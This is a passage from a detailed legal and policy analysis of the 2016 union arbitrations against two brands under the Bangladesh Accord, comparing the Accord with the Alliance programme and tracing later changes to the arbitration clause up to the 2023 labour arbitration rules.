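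The tribunal thought that neither general practice settled the matter, and it considered the Accord itself. The agreement had grown out of the Rana Plaza disaster. When the cases began, it had more than 200 signatories and covered more than 1,600 factories and more than two million workers. The ILO and several governments had a role in it, labour groups had signed it as witnesses, and the text and many factory records were already public. The tribunal found that all this created "a genuine public interest", including among people who were not parties but would be affected by its reading of the contract.

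Other considerations favoured the brands. Under the UNCITRAL Rules, hearings are private unless the parties agree otherwise, and an award becomes public only if all parties consent or the law requires disclosure. Article 19 of the Accord kept confidential which brands bought from which factories. The tribunal chose a compromise: the PCA would announce the cases and publish the tribunal's decisions with confidential passages removed, but would not name the brands.

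Article 19 is a slightly awkward basis for withholding the respondents' names. It protected the link between a brand and particular factories, but the list of signatory brands was public, so naming a respondent would not by itself have revealed its suppliers. The arbitrators may have worried that readers could identify those factories by combining a name with the details of the case and the factory reports on the Accord's website. Still, a company reading Article 19 when it signed could reasonably have expected less protection than the arbitrators gave.

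The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 4* (2017) sets out the detailed rules. Each side had 21 days after a ruling to propose deletions. The other side then had 14 days to object, and the side seeking the deletion had another 14 to respond. A disputed passage stayed out of the published version until the tribunal decided. Confidential information included anything from which a reader could infer a brand's identity. For the admissibility decision, the tribunal accepted all the deletions the brands requested, and the public copy omits even the dates of the committee's meetings about the charges.

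A party could still disclose confidential material when necessary, for example to enforce an award, comply with stock exchange rules or answer questions from possible investors and lenders. Workers in a brand's supplier factories, however, had no right to know about the case. The tribunal could allow further disclosure if someone showed a need that outweighed the parties' interest in secrecy.

Thomas, Hlavkova and El-Hosseny, in *Bangladesh Accord arbitrations signal new beginnings*, regard this kind of selective secrecy as one reason arbitration is a compelling choice for such disputes. They wrote for Freshfields, a firm that advises companies and would naturally see the appeal. Secrecy can help, because a brand that fears public accusations may refuse to sign any agreement with an arbitration clause. But it also removes one of the main deterrents to breaking a safety promise, because shoppers,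 investors and other unions cannot react to a claim against a company they cannot identify.

### What a breach would have cost

On 19 September 2017 the tribunal decided that the next stage of the cases would determine whether either brand had broken Article 12 or Article 22 and, if so, what kinds of remedy were available. The parties disagreed about how far this stage should address questions of money, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2017) sets out their proposals.

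The unions proposed two formulas, one for each fund that the brands would have to pay into:

Repair fund = average repair cost per factory × number of factories for which the brand was liable

Hazard pay for a factory = number of employees × days the repairs were overdue × daily hazard pay

Under the first formula, the average cost would be calculated separately for each tier, using a random sample of perhaps a fifth of each brand's supplier factories and taking account of factory size and number of workers. The unions admitted that they lacked the information to draw this sample, although they had hired an expert to estimate repair costs. Factories and workers would later apply for payments from the funds, and the tribunal would settle disputes about how the funds were run.

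The unions suggested hazard pay of at least 30 per cent of wages. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers who each earn $3 a day, and it finishes its repairs 200 days late. The brand would owe each worker an extra 90 cents a day, or $180,000 in total. For 150 such factories, it would owe $27 million. The wage and the delay are invented, but the example shows why the formula would have worried a brand with many late suppliers.

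Hazard pay had a weaker legal basis than repair costs. Article 22 of the Accord dealt expressly with whether suppliers could afford repairs, but the Accord did not mention hazard pay. The unions relied on Articles 13 and 15, which covered wages during repairs and the right to refuse unsafe work, and on examples of hazard pay at the United Nations and in the US government.

The brands replied that it was wasteful to work out sums before the tribunal had found a breach. They were still carrying out their duties under the Accord, so the number of unfinished repairs would keep changing. They preferred that the tribunal answer a list of legal questions, including whether the unions were entitled to each remedy and whether the answers differed between tiers or between active and inactive factories.

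The tribunal accepted the brands' list as a sensible starting point but ordered both sides to argue about the formulas as well, including what the hazard rate should be. It would not collect data or calculate amounts at this stage, and it postponed the question of how factories and workers would claim.

Even a complete victory for the unions at the hearing scheduled for March 2018 would therefore not have set an amount for the brands to pay. The Accord was due to expire that May, and a procedure that had already taken more than a year would have needed another round, perhaps a long one, before any money reached a factory.

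### The fight over documents

The brands filed a joint defence on 29 September 2017, and each side then asked for the other's documents. The unions made 21 requests, seeking the brands' factory audits, their correspondence with suppliers about repairs, and any appeals from suppliers for financial help, with the brands' replies. A brand that had ignored a supplier's request for a loan would have struggled to defend itself under Article 22.

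The unions argued that only the brands had the full list of their suppliers and knew the terms agreed with each one. The brands objected that such broad requests would in effect make them prove their innocence factory by factory. They also complained of unequal access, because IndustriALL and UNI sat on the Steering Committee and so had papers about how the Accord had worked in practice that the brands had never seen. The brands made 24 requests.

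In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 5* (2017), the tribunal largely accepted the unions' view of which factories and years were relevant, but only for the exchange of documents. The relevant factories were all those each brand had listed since joining the Accord, including any it had since dropped. For the most burdensome requests, the tribunal limited the unions to the factories the brands had already chosen to rely on, plus ten more of the unions' choice. Letting the unions choose some of the factories was a sensible check, since a brand will tend to build its defence around the factories where it behaved best.

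The order of 7 November gave both sides two weeks to produce documents. The brands had already agreed to hand over the papers behind the correspondence logs in their defence, and those alone came to more than 20,000 documents. On the evening of the deadline, they told the unions that they would miss it. The unions responded by holding back their own documents until noon the next day, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2017). In that order, dated 22 November, the tribunal gave the brands more time, confirmed that the unions could choose ten extra factories for each brand, not five, and narrowed the request for audits to those connected with the Accord.

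The next day, the unions and the first brand asked to suspend their case for 21 days. No public document explains why they settled when they did. The demand for documents may have driven the first brand to settle, but the two sides could already have been talking for months.

The second case continued, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 7* (2017) moved its hearing back by a few days, to 17–21 March 2018. The brand committed to finish handing over its documents by the end of November, and on 9 January the unions filed their second round of arguments, with more evidence and expert reports.

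By then one of the unions' experts had surveyed factories, promising them anonymity. The brand asked for each factory's answers, with codes in place of names, and argued that it could not otherwise test the expert's conclusions. The unions had supplied the results question by question and said that going further would be very burdensome and raise confidentiality problems. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2018), dated 10 January, the tribunal declined to order disclosure of the full answers. The brand's lawyers could question the expert at the hearing, and the missing data might count against the survey. Anyone gathering evidence from factories that depend on a brand for orders will face the same problem, because promising anonymity persuades managers to answer but makes their answers harder to verify.

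The second case settled eight days later.

### The settlements

| | First brand (2016-36) | Second brand (2016-37) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of arbitration | 8 July 2016 | 11 October 2016 |
| Settlement | 15 December 2017 | 18 January 2018 |
| Time from notice to settlement | About 17 months | About 15 months |
| Amount | Undisclosed | $2.3 million |
| Factories covered | Undisclosed | More than 150 |
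| Termination | 17 July 2018 | 17 July 2018 |

Levine and Ambast, one of whom had been the tribunal's secretary, write that the parties reported the settlements on 18 January and 26 June 2018, but seem to have mixed up the events. According to the termination order, the parties reported on 26 June that the first brand had done what it promised.

Little is public about the first settlement. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* (2017) mentions only "substantial funds" for repairs at the brand's suppliers. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that the brand in the second case agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund through which the two federations support workers in global supply chains.

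When the cases closed, IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reported that "the brands" had paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs. This sounds like a total for both brands, which probably explains some of the confusion about the amount. The more specific January announcement attributes the whole $2.3 million to the second brand. The two statements are compatible if "more than" refers to the first brand's undisclosed payment. The combined sum was therefore above $2.3 million, but only the parties know by how much.

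Spread evenly, $2 million comes to a little over $13,000 for each of the 150 factories. That would help with fire doors or an alarm system, but it probably wouldn't pay for major structural work. The unions had originally asked for the full estimated cost of every outstanding repair, plus hazard pay. Brands had paid so little before that IndustriALL could still describe the settlement as one of the largest payments a brand had made to deal with dangers in its supply chain.

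The settlements required certain conditions to be met by 30 April 2018, and the parties suspended the arbitrations until 15 May instead of ending them. After that date any party could restart its case by giving notice. This was a good design because, if a brand did not pay, the unions could return to a tribunal that already knew the dispute. Both brands had met their obligations by 26 June, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018), and the tribunal closed the cases three weeks later. The parties did not use their option to have the tribunal record the settlements as awards, which are easier to enforce abroad than ordinary contracts, but the brands had already performed by then.

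According to the termination order in the first case, the unions and the brand each paid half the costs of the PCA and the tribunal. Those costs excluded lawyers' fees, which are usually the largest expense in such a case. The American law firm Covington & Burling represented the unions free of charge, and IndustriALL credits it with making both settlements possible. Two global federations with seats on the Steering Committee needed donated legal work to enforce a contract they had negotiated. A small Bangladeshi union had the same formal right to bring a claim but would have struggled to use it.

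### How much the settlements prove

IndustriALL's general secretary, Valter Sanches, called the second settlement proof that legally binding mechanisms can hold multinational companies to account. The federation cites repair figures from the brand's suppliers as evidence. When the unions filed the case in October 2016, none of the brand's known supplier factories had finished its repairs. Every one had at least one high-risk hazard, and some had no sprinklers or fire doors. A year later, one factory had increased its completed repairs from about half to more than 90 per cent, and the unions say the case spurred several others to make progress.

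These figures come from the winning side and have no comparison group. Factories across the Accord were making repairs during the same period, and by January 2018 they had fixed 83 per cent of the hazards found in the first round of inspections. Some of the second brand's suppliers would therefore presumably have improved without the arbitration, though many had still fixed only about 50 per cent of their hazards when the brand settled.

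Late repairs at a factory also do not prove that the brand it supplied broke the Accord. Only about 500 of the more than 1,800 inspected factories had completed at least 90 per cent of their repairs by then. If every overdue repair put a brand in breach, most signatories were probably in breach, yet the unions had brought cases against only two.

The payments are stronger evidence. The Steering Committee had considered both charges without reaching a result, and neither brand then had to do anything more. After the unions went to arbitration, both brands agreed to fund repairs. This is hard to explain without the arbitration clause, even if the brands only wanted to avoid legal costs and bad publicity. Companies settle weak claims for those reasons too, so the payments are not an admission that either brand had broken the Accord. But without a contract the unions would have had no claim to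 settle, and the survivors who sued Loblaw without a contract lost before trial.

The case for scepticism is that other companies learned very little from the settlements. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord’s binding arbitration process scores legal win* (2017) reports Jenny Holdcroft, the union federation's assistant general secretary, as saying that the admissibility ruling showed brands they could not shirk their responsibilities. Brands did learn from the ruling that they could be taken to arbitration, but not what they would have to do to win. A published award would have shown them that even with the brands' names removed, and the confidentiality rules provided for such an award. By settling, the unions got money for repairs sooner but gave up the chance of a ruling that might have influenced more than 200 other companies. That was probably the right choice for the workers concerned,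 because the Accord was about to expire and dangerous factories were still in use.

The procedure may also not have suited the disputes. The International Accord (2023), the programme's successor, later published its own arbitration rules for labour agreements. According to their introduction, the two cases exposed the challenges of using the UNCITRAL Rules, which were designed for businesses with claims about money, in disputes about workers' rights and safety.

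By the summer of 2018, a brand could predict with some confidence that a tied committee would not keep it out of arbitration, and that a tribunal would probably order it to disclose its files. Nearly everything else was unsettled. No tribunal had decided whether either brand broke the Accord, what a brand had to do when a supplier missed a deadline, how to tell whether a brand's prices made repairs "financially feasible", or which country's law governed those questions. Nor had any tribunal ruled on whether a brand could refuse to arbitrate under the 2013 text.

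## The Alliance, a rival programme without arbitration

On 10 July 2013, eight weeks after H&M announced that it would sign the Accord, Wal-Mart, Gap and 15 other North American companies launched their own safety programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Much like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories, published lists of them and pressed their owners to make repairs. But no union was a party to it, and nobody could take a member to arbitration.

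The Alliance grew to 29 members, which together bought most of North America's clothing imports from Bangladesh, and it closed at the end of 2018. It ran alongside the Accord in the same industry for about five years, so it is the nearest thing to a test of how the Accord would have done without its arbitration clause, though not a very clean one.

### Why the American retailers refused to sign

In May 2013 Gap's chief executive, Glenn Murphy, told shareholders that they should care if the company signed something with "unlimited legal liability and risk". The remark appears in *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers’ Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord*, a New York Times article reprinted by FDRA, an American footwear trade body.

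Murphy worried mainly about American courts. If a factory burned down, lawyers for the victims' families might sue a retailer in the United States and use its promises in the Accord as evidence that it had accepted responsibility. John Coffee, a professor of corporate law, said in the article that this worried American companies more than European ones because courts in Europe generally prohibited class actions, did not let lawyers work for a share of the winnings, and made the loser pay both sides' fees. But Coffee thought the retailers' worry might be out of date, because a month earlier, in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum*, the US Supreme Court had sharply limited lawsuits over harm done abroad.

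Each side had a favourite precedent. Johan Lubbe, a legal adviser to the National Retail Federation, cited the University of Wisconsin, which had sued Adidas for $1.8 million in severance pay owed to workers at an Indonesian factory. Scott Nova of the Worker Rights Consortium replied that Adidas had signed a licensing contract with more specific duties than the Accord's. Nova also recalled that Gap, Wal-Mart and other retailers had paid $20 million in 2003 to settle claims by 30,000 garment workers on Saipan. No safety accord existed then, so refusing to sign one was no guarantee against lawsuits. (Saipan is American territory, however, which made an American court a much easier place to sue.)

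The legal worry had some basis. The workers in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* lost because Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without promising to do so, whereas the Accord would have contained a promise. But a clause denying rights to outsiders would have addressed much of that worry, and the Alliance's own contract has one. Gap described itself as "six sentences away" from signing, according to Inter Press Service's *U.S. Retailers Holding Out on Bangladesh Safety Agreement* (2013), but it wanted more than such a clause. It proposed making expulsion the only sanction, which would have removed the unions' claims as well as those of victims' families. PVH and Abercrombie & Fitch, which faced the same American courts, signed the Accord anyway.

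Gap had a better argument about money. Its spokesman pointed out that the Accord did not say how to divide the cost of repairs between a factory and its customers, or among the customers. Some experts expected repairs to cost at least $500,000 per factory on average. Paul Lister, legal director of Primark's parent company, agreed that the text was imperfect but thought the signatories could work out the details.

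The retailers also objected to sharing control. Wal-Mart considered governance and dispute resolution in its supply chain to be matters for "retailers, suppliers and government". The National Retail Federation complained of a "narrow agenda driven by special interests", meaning the unions, and called the arbitration clause legally questionable, as Fox Business' *U.S. retail group criticizes Bangladesh safety accord* reported. The unions thought the real objection was to sharing control. Philip Jennings, the head of UNI, called the fear of lawsuits "a straw man", and Jyrki Raina, his counterpart at IndustriALL, said European retailers were used to negotiating with unions. H&M's sustainability manager said a legally binding text "was not a big issue" for the company.

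### What the members agreed

The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement* is a contract among retailers. It is governed by New York law, whereas the Accord named no governing law. Each member paid into a fund according to the value of its exports from Bangladesh. Members with exports below $25 million paid at most $62,500 a year, and those above $250 million paid $1 million. That top rate was double the Accord's annual cap, so membership fees cannot explain why the largest retailers stayed out of the Accord.

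The fund paid for administration, training and a telephone helpline for workers, with a tenth set aside for people who lost work while their factory was under repair. It generally did not pay for the repairs. Some members offered factories loans on terms they set themselves, but lending was "not a condition of membership".

Under the Alliance, each retailer chose inspectors from a list that a committee of experts had approved, whereas an independent Safety Inspector directed the Accord's inspections. The Alliance published a monthly list of factories and their repairs and, like the Accord, kept secret which companies bought from which factory.

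A member promised not to buy from any factory that it had itself "deemed to be unsafe", which left the most important judgement to the retailer. In practice the Alliance was stricter. Boudreau reports in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* that a factory that failed to comply was barred from supplying any member. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in this way.

The agreement was much more lenient with the retailers. Under Article 10.4, outsiders gained no rights and members waived all claims against one another. Any alleged breach had to be handled under the Alliance's bylaws, which allowed the board to expel a member by a two-thirds vote.

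A member could also leave, but it owed the unpaid part of five years' fees if it left in the first two years, and one extra year's fee if it left later. A retailer that stopped buying clothes from Bangladesh owed no exit fee. The most any company could lose, including what it had already paid, was therefore $5 million. International Labor Rights Forum and Worker Rights Consortium's *Labor Rights Watchdogs Call Walmart/Gap Plan a Sham* (2013) compares this sum with Wal-Mart's annual revenue of more than $400 billion, which works out to $5 million in less than seven minutes.

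The two groups published their criticism on the day of the launch. They objected that workers had no part in running the programme and that retailers had no duty to pay for repairs. They also pointed out that the agreement did not mention a worker's right to refuse dangerous work, which the Accord protected. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014) later obliged members to require their factories to respect that right. Public criticism probably helped bring about this change without an arbitrator. But two thirds of the members could have removed the clause just as easily, and no worker or union could have enforced it against a retailer.

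### Repair rates under both programmes

*Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, collected figures from both programmes in early 2017. The table adds figures for the following spring. The Accord's come from Dunning, and the Alliance's from The Financial Express' *Alliance completes 88pc garment factory remediation work* and Fibre2Fashion's *Alliance announces progress in Bangladesh factory safety* (2018).

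| Date | Measure | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Factories in the programme | 1,580 | 676 |
| Early 2017 | Hazards fixed | 75% | 75.2% |
| Early 2017 | Factories behind schedule | 94% | 35% |
| Early 2017 | Factories cut off | 60 | 145 |
| Spring 2018 | Factories in the programme | 1,620 | 666 |
| Spring 2018 | Hazards fixed | 84% | 88% |

On these numbers, the Alliance, which had no arbitration, did at least as well as the Accord. It also improved faster while the unions' two cases were under way. Its rate rose by about thirteen points in roughly a year, while the Accord's rose by nine between February 2017 and April 2018. If the arbitrations scared other Accord brands into speeding up repairs, the effect is not visible in the totals.

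When the Alliance finished in December 2018, 93 per cent of repairs were done and 428 factories had completed their initial repair plans, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. A later Accord report put that programme's overall progress at 90 per cent, but 1,120 of its 1,610 factories were still behind schedule, according to RMG Bangladesh's *1,120 Accord-listed RMG units behind schedule in remediation*.

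There are several reasons not to make too much of the Alliance's lead. One is that each programme calculated its rate from the factories still in it, so cutting off a slow factory raised the average without fixing anything. By April 2017 the Alliance had cut off more than one in six of its factories, and the Accord fewer than one in 25. If these factories had fixed 40 per cent of their hazards, and every factory had started with the same number of hazards, adding them back would lower the Alliance's rate from 75 to 69 per cent and the Accord's from 75 to 74. The 40 per cent is invented, but any low figure would put the Accord ahead.

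Even the Alliance's remediation figure for that spring is uncertain. NYU Stern took 75.2 per cent from the Alliance's website, while Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance completes 72% of remediation work* took its figure from a press conference on 11 April. The three-point difference between these figures is larger than the difference between the two programmes' figures.

The Accord's rate included repairs that factories had reported but engineers had not yet checked, and factory managers' reports are not always reliable. *Supplement to “Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law”* (Boudreau, 2024) compares what senior managers at Alliance factories said about their progress with the Alliance's records. In the group of factories used as a baseline, 30 per cent of managers overstated their progress.

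In a single percentage, a loose cable also counts as much as an overloaded column. By April 2018 the Accord's engineers had found 134,489 hazards, of which 68,102 were electrical, 45,271 concerned fire safety and 21,116 were structural. A programme that fixed every electrical and fire hazard but no structural ones would have scored 84 per cent, the same rate the Accord reported. That isn't what happened, but NYU Stern found in 2017 that structural repairs lagged well behind the others. More usefully, the Alliance reported that 264 of its 290 factories that needed structural strengthening had finished it by March 2018.

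Counts of finished factories are also hard to compare. Only 120 of the Accord's 1,699 factories were fully repaired in October 2017, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord admits major safety concerns remain*. Five months later the Alliance counted 322 of 666 as finished, but it included any factory that had completed all the "material" items on its plan.

Even better data would not show whether arbitration made a difference, because the programmes differed in so many other ways. Retailers chose which one to join, and the Alliance's members included some of the largest buyers in the world. A factory owner who depends on Wal-Mart has a strong reason to install sprinklers, whatever contract Wal-Mart has signed.

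The two programmes also shared some factories, where any repair that one obtained benefited both. IndustriALL's Jenny Holdcroft complained in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* that brands outside the renewed Accord were "getting a free ride". If Holdcroft was right, the Accord deserves credit for some of the Alliance's success. Both programmes also worked under the same public pressure after Rana Plaza, and journalists constantly compared them, so the Alliance might have achieved less without a stricter rival.

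### Studies with a comparison group

Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, avoided most of these problems by running a randomised trial inside the Alliance. In July 2013 Bangladesh had amended its labour law to require a safety committee, half workers and half managers, in every factory with at least 50 workers. By mid-2017 only 210 of the 1,549 factories under government supervision, about 14 per cent, had formed one, according to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. NYU Stern's counts from a few months earlier give about 21 per cent for both the Accord and the Alliance. Foreign buyers therefore seem to have made some difference, but these figures show no additional effect from arbitration.

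The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. Each factory already had a committee, at least on paper. Boudreau randomly chose 41 factories to go through the Alliance's enforcement programme first, while the other 43 waited. At each factory in the first group, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days, approved a plan of activities and then monitored the committee for six months. These factories had to send evidence of each activity within a few days, and repeated failure moved them towards suspension. Researchers visited both groups three times over nine to ten months, and on the later visits an assessor checked physical safety on the factory floor.

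Enforcement raised compliance with the committee law by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely factories vary). The stronger committees raised an index of physical safety and safety awareness by 0.16 standard deviations. Both effects are small but real. At the 62 factories with usable records, the share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by 15 to 16 per cent. Boudreau found no sign that factories cut wages or jobs to pay for the improvements, or that output per hour fell.

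The benefits went mostly to well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A few months after the close monitoring ended, the gain in compliance remained, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that retailers can make factories safer without an arbitration clause. The Alliance helped to fund the research but had no right to review the paper before Boudreau circulated it. The trial's main limitation is that it tested committees, not the strengthening of buildings, and deaths were too rare to measure. All 84 factories also faced suspension if they neglected their building repairs, and three dropped out of the study for that reason. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding supervision to that threat, not the effect of the threat itself.

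A 2019 study of Gap's suppliers by Amengual and Distelhorst, which Boudreau summarises, provides evidence on the threat of lost orders. It compares factories just below the cut-off between audit grades with closely similar factories just above it. A failing grade improved a factory's compliance if Gap combined it with a threat to reduce orders. This fits the history of the codes of conduct before 2013, when audits found violations and the buyers kept ordering.

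Publicity can also work, sometimes indirectly. Boudreau cites research by Harrison and Scorse on the campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok in Indonesia. The campaigns led the government to raise the minimum wage. Workers' real pay rose substantially, at some cost to their employers but with no significant loss of jobs.

### Who paid for the repairs

Inspections, public lists and the threat of lost orders put pressure on the factory owner, but none of them makes a brand pay for anything.

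Using the Alliance's own estimate, NYU Stern put the cost of a full set of repairs at $250,000 to $350,000 per factory, or $169 million to $237 million for the Alliance's 676 factories. At the launch, members had spoken of making $110 million in loans available. Even if all of it had been lent, factory owners would have had to find the rest elsewhere and repay the loans. The prices their customers paid may not have helped. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) describes a "sourcing squeeze" on suppliers in Bangladesh in the years since Rana Plaza.

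Observers disagreed about whether the Accord did more than the Alliance to make brands fund repairs. The International Labor Rights Forum and the Worker Rights Consortium wrote that Accord brands had to pay whatever it took to make their factories safe. NYU Stern concluded that neither programme firmly obliged brands to fund repairs, and that nobody had to help an owner who could not afford them. The text of the Accord falls between these views. Article 22 obliged brands to make repairs affordable, but only signatories could enforce it, which excluded factory owners.

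The unions' second case secured repair money equal to about a twentieth of NYU Stern's estimate for full repairs at the factories involved. Many of those factories had already done part of the work. The sum was small, but the unions could not have brought a similar claim against an Alliance member.

Fear of an arbitration claim might also have led brands to lend money to suppliers or pay them higher prices. The repair rates cannot confirm or exclude this, because a strengthened column counts as one fixed hazard whether the owner, a brand or a bank paid for it. Such support would affect the rates only if it funded repairs that owners could not otherwise afford, and the Accord's higher numbers of factories behind schedule do not suggest that it did.

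The American retailers had feared unlimited liability in 2013, but the arbitration clause does not seem to have driven away companies that had experience of it. Dunning reports that by June 2018 about 176 of the Accord's 220 companies (80 per cent) had signed its extension, and so accepted arbitration again. After the Alliance closed, 22 of its 29 members (76 per cent) joined Nirapon, a successor that took on similar work.

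## How later Accords changed the arbitration clause

Most of the Accord's companies signed an extension in 2018 that included a revised arbitration clause, and brands and unions revised the clause again in 2021 and 2023. The revisions dealt with most of the procedural problems in the two 2016 cases but barely changed the promises those cases were about.

| Agreement | In force | Arbitration clause |
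|---|---|---|
| 2013 Accord | May 2013 to May 2018 | Committee vote, then arbitration, with no seat, administrator or governing law |
| 2018 Accord | May 2018 to August 2021 | Adds Dutch law, a seat in The Hague, administration by the PCA, a staff investigation and mediation |
| 2021 International Accord | September 2021 to October 2023 | Adds an optional streamlined procedure |
| 2023 International Accord | November 2023 to December 2026, renewable to 2029 | Requires a committee decision on the merits, then a single arbitrator under new labour rules |

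### A seat, a law and an investigator

In the first cases, the two sides chose The Hague as the seat only after their dispute had begun, and they never agreed on a governing law. The 2018 text specified Dutch law in advance and provided that arbitrations would be "seated in The Hague and administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration", wording that the Court quoted when it closed the first cases. If a brand refused to take part, a union would now know which country's courts could help. Dutch law also ordinarily lets a party demand performance of a contract, not just damages, so a tribunal could more easily order a brand to keep its promises about repairs.

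The 2018 agreement also changed the committee stage. In 2016 the investigators had come from the two opposing sides. Under the new process, a member of the Secretariat, the Accord's permanent staff, investigated and gave the committee the facts and a recommendation, according to Pineda's *Extension Of The Bangladesh Accord Commitments* (2021). The parties could also try mediation before arbitration. Committee members could still vote with their own side, but they would be arguing about the same facts. IndustriALL's *The 2018 Bangladesh Accord* lists the "clarified dispute resolution process" among the lessons of the previous four years.

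Pineda points out that the 2018 clause still named the UNCITRAL Model Law instead of the UNCITRAL Rules, a mistake Alford had noticed in 2013. The mistake remained after two arbitrations, and a reluctant brand could have used it to cause delay.

### From an optional procedure to a compulsory one

UNI's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, thought the first cases had ended well but did not want to repeat them. UNI Global Union's *GS Hoffman addresses international labour relations body about new rules* (2024) reports that Hoffman told a labour relations conference that arbitration under the UNCITRAL Rules was "simply too expensive and onerous". UNI and IndustriALL therefore developed their own rules in consultation with the PCA, the International Accord's *International Labour Arbitration and Conciliation Rules* (2021), dated 2 July.

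The following month, brands and unions concluded a new agreement, which the International Accord's *Agreement on new, expanded Accord* (2021) said included "an optional streamlined arbitration process". This presumably meant the new rules. If both sides had to choose the option after a dispute arose, it would have done little for a union, because a brand that expects to lose has no reason to speed up the case. The committee was also supposed to adopt a new process for handling complaints. Until it did, the 2013 procedures applied, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* (2021).

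The 2023 agreement made the labour rules compulsory. Under the text published by the International Accord (2023), a dispute now goes through these steps:

1. A member of the Secretariat investigates and tries to settle the dispute.
2. If that fails, the Steering Committee receives the findings and looks for a solution that both sides can accept.
3. If there is none, the committee "shall issue a decision on the merits" and determine what must be done to put things right.
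4. Either side can appeal to a single arbitrator, whom the parties choose together. They can try mediation first.

The third step, which requires the committee to decide, responds to the tied votes of 2016. The committee can still tie, however, because brands and unions have equal numbers of seats and the agreement gives the neutral chair no casting vote. If it does, a brand could argue again that there is no decision to appeal. The brand would probably lose, because the tribunal's reasons for rejecting that argument in 2017 apply just as well to the new text. A sentence allowing arbitration whenever the committee fails to decide by a fixed date would have settled the matter. The committee's separate Dispute Resolution Process, which sets the deadlines, might contain such a sentence, but it would be safer in the contract, because a brand could again object that the Process is incompatible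 with the contract.

### Speed and evidence under the labour rules

The labour rules set a target of 180 days from the notice of arbitration to the award. In the first of the 2016 cases, the parties took 210 days to get three arbitrators in place.

The process is faster mainly because the parties submit more at the start and argue less. The union sets out its whole case in the notice, with its evidence if possible, and the brand has 30 days to answer. If they cannot agree on an arbitrator within two weeks, the PCA sends both sides a list of at least three names. Each side deletes the names it objects to and ranks the rest, and the PCA appoints one of those remaining. Under the *Timeline* (2021) drawn up for the rules, the arbitrator takes office on about day 30 and holds a hearing between days 75 and 90. In the earlier cases, the second brand's hearing was set for 17 months after the notice.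 The 180-day limit is a strong expectation, but the PCA can extend it if the arbitrator asks.

The fast timetable could hurt the union, which usually needs the brand's records to prove its case. Under the *International Labour Arbitration and Conciliation Rules* (2021), the union must plead its case before seeing those records. A summary of the rules lists limits on discovery, the exchange of evidence before a hearing, among the ways to save time.

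In return, the arbitrator may reverse the burden of proof if a brand withholds documents that the arbitrator has ordered it to produce. A brand that refused to disclose its letters to a supplier might then have to prove that it had demanded the repairs. The Secretariat's investigation should also give the union some evidence before the case starts, though the agreement does not specify which records a brand must show the investigator.

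One risk of using a single arbitrator is that nobody can outvote an arbitrator who misreads the contract, as two members of a three-person panel could. The losing side still cannot appeal on the merits.

### Who pays, and what the public learns

In the first cases, the unions paid half of each deposit. One arbitrator should cost much less than three, and the PCA can reduce fees that it finds excessive. The labour rules also let the arbitrator ask a large brand for a bigger deposit than it asks of a small union, and they forbid deposits that would unduly obstruct a party's participation.

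The loser in principle pays the costs of the arbitration, although the arbitrator can divide them differently after considering each side's finances and the public interest. The PCA may also charge them to a dedicated fund, if one exists. Each side usually pays its own lawyers. A shorter case needs less legal work, but a small union without free lawyers would still have to pay for that work, and it might also have to pay the arbitration costs if it lost.

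The labour rules reverse the 2017 approach to publicity. The PCA publishes the parties' names soon after the arbitrator first meets with them. The notice, the brand's response and all orders and awards also become public, with confidential passages removed. Hearings remain private unless the parties agree to open them.

A brand could still argue for anonymity. The rules protect anything that the arbitration agreement makes confidential, and the 2023 Accord, like the original, keeps secret which companies buy from which factories. That secrecy helped the brands in 2017, but the argument should be weaker now because an arbitrator could name the brand and redact the factories' names.

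The labour rules fill two other gaps in the 2013 clause. They treat every dispute brought under them as commercial for the purposes of the New York Convention, which helps in countries that enforce only commercial awards. They also list remedies, including money, orders to perform the contract and guarantees that the breach will not happen again, and they allow penalties for ignoring an order.

An arbitrator can also make temporary orders to prevent serious harm while a case is under way. In the example of the overloaded column, a union might ask the arbitrator to bar the Swedish brand from placing orders until the owner installs temporary supports. But the union would usually have to wait about a month for an arbitrator, which is still too long if the building is about to fail.

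In 2023, the brands accepted these rules for every dispute, though they might reasonably have objected that the unions wrote the rules and are also the most likely claimants. Perhaps the brands also wanted to avoid 17 months of legal bills.

### The Hague Rules

The labour rules adapt *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration*, which modify the UNCITRAL Rules for disputes over the effects of business on human rights. Claes Cronstedt, Jan Eijsbouts and Robert Thompson began the Hague project, and a drafting team joined them in 2017. The rules were published in December 2019 after more than five years' work. Pineda notes that many features of the Hague Rules are designed with claims by individuals in mind.

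No arbitration under the Hague Rules seems to have become public, probably because both sides must consent to it. A villager whose river a mining company has polluted usually has no contract with the company, and the company has little reason to agree to arbitration after the damage is done. Good drafting cannot solve this. It is less of a problem for the labour rules because hundreds of companies have accepted them in advance, in a contract with someone who can bring a claim.

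### What the brands still promise

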